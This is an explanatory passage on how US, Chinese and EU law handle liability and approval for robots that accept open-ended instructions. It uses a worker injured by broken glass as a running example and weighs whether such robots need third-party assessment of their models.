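American workplace law regulates employers rather than approving robots. According to AIplusInfo's *Introduction to Robot Safety Standards*, OSHA relies on two general rules after robot incidents, the General Duty Clause and a regulation on machine guarding. The General Duty Clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Both rules predate robots that take instructions. If a worker cut a hand on broken glass, OSHA could argue that the glass was a recognised hazard and that the company should have assessed the job, but the injury might not be serious enough for the General Duty Clause.

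The worker would normally receive workers' compensation from the employer's insurance without proving fault. In exchange, most states bar the worker from suing the employer. The worker can still sue the robot maker, the integrator or the model developer under state product liability law for a defective design or inadequate warnings. As in Europe, much would depend on whether the maker should have foreseen the request. This puts considerable pressure on makers, because the worker can often sue every party except the employer that gave the careless instruction.

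The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of home robots, and companies must report defects that could create a substantial hazard. But US law has no general counterpart to the European declaration of conformity. Makers in the US learn whether their approach to open-ended requests was acceptable mostly from standards committees and, after an accident, from juries.

In China, the Civil Code lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation from either the producer or the seller. The Product Quality Law defines a defect as an unreasonable danger to people or property. Where national or industry standards exist to protect health and safety, a product that fails to meet them is also defective. China's work in 2026 on standards for humanoid robots therefore matters for liability as well as design. If such a standard required a robot to reject tasks outside a stated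 list, a robot that accepted the glass task would be easy to call defective.

Chinese producers also have duties after the sale. If a producer discovers a defect in a product already in use, the Civil Code requires it to take measures such as warnings or a recall, and makes it liable for further harm if it acts too late. If a fleet of robots shares one model, a single accident with glass could give the producer notice of a defect in every robot. The producer could fix them all with one update, which is much faster than recalling them.

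### Do open-ended robots need a new kind of approval?

Many manufacturers believe that existing machinery law is enough. It already requires that errors in the control logic do not lead to hazardous situations, whether that logic is a script or a neural network. Independent limits on speed, force and distance work the same way whatever instruction the robot receives. Outside examiners already assess learned safety functions. On this view, a separate approval for the model would mostly repeat work the manufacturer has already done.

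DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), from the trade association for Europe's digital industry, welcomed the removal of machinery from the AI Act's direct duties for this reason. The association estimates that a typical small or medium-sized company would save up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year, though this is the industry's own figure. The saving matters more to companies that sell few robots. A cost of €600,000 comes to €600 per robot for a company that sells 1,000, but €60,000 per robot for a start-up that sells ten.

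The argument is convincing for collisions and crushing, but much less so for the glass case, in which a worker was hurt even though every safety function worked. The rule that errors in the control logic must not create hazards applies there, but a maker that declares its own compliance has no agreed method for showing that a model meets this rule across thousands of possible requests.

The opposing view is that the law should approve the model together with its operating envelope. Ando's work supports much of this view, though he does not call for a new legal licence. He argues that existing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, fail to account for changes in behaviour caused by a prompt or an update.

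Ando also warns that robots which quietly depend on human help can turn people into a "moral crumple zone", meaning that people take the blame for failures of a system they hardly control. The supervisor in the glass case could easily be blamed this way, because the robot accepted the request without objection and nobody had told the supervisor that typing it amounted to approving a new application.

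Under this kind of approval, an outside body might test a particular version of the model within the envelope the maker had stated, and test it again after a significant update. If a request fell outside the envelope, the robot would have to hand over to a person or move to a safe state. If asked to clear up the glass, the robot would reply that it is approved only for boxes, and the supervisor would sweep up the glass instead.

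The word "glass" in a request is easy to detect, but if the supervisor had typed "clear the aisle", the robot would have had to notice the shards with its cameras and understand that they were not part of the job. An examiner would also face the same shortage of test methods as the maker. The EU cited late standards as a reason for postponing its high-risk duties, so requiring approvals before anyone has agreed on the tests could create a long queue without improving safety much.

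The EU could require third-party assessment of general-purpose robots without passing a new law, because the Machinery Regulation allows the Commission to add categories of machinery to the list for which such assessment is compulsory. A category qualifies if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets one of several further conditions, one of which is uncertainty in the existing methods of risk assessment for new technologies. There is a good case that robots that accept open-ended tasks meet that condition. The Commission could limit the category to robots that work among people without a fence, so that it would cover a humanoid in a kitchen but not a box-moving arm in a cage.

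The European Commission has to consider past accidents and near misses when judging how serious the risk is. It has commissioned a study of accident data, but it told the April meeting that the data mainly concern workplaces. It had tried to include accidents elsewhere through the European Injury Database, but the database's structure was incompatible. Participants at the meeting also stressed the need to establish whether the machine was at fault in each accident, which for an instructed robot would mean recording what it was asked to do as well as the injury.
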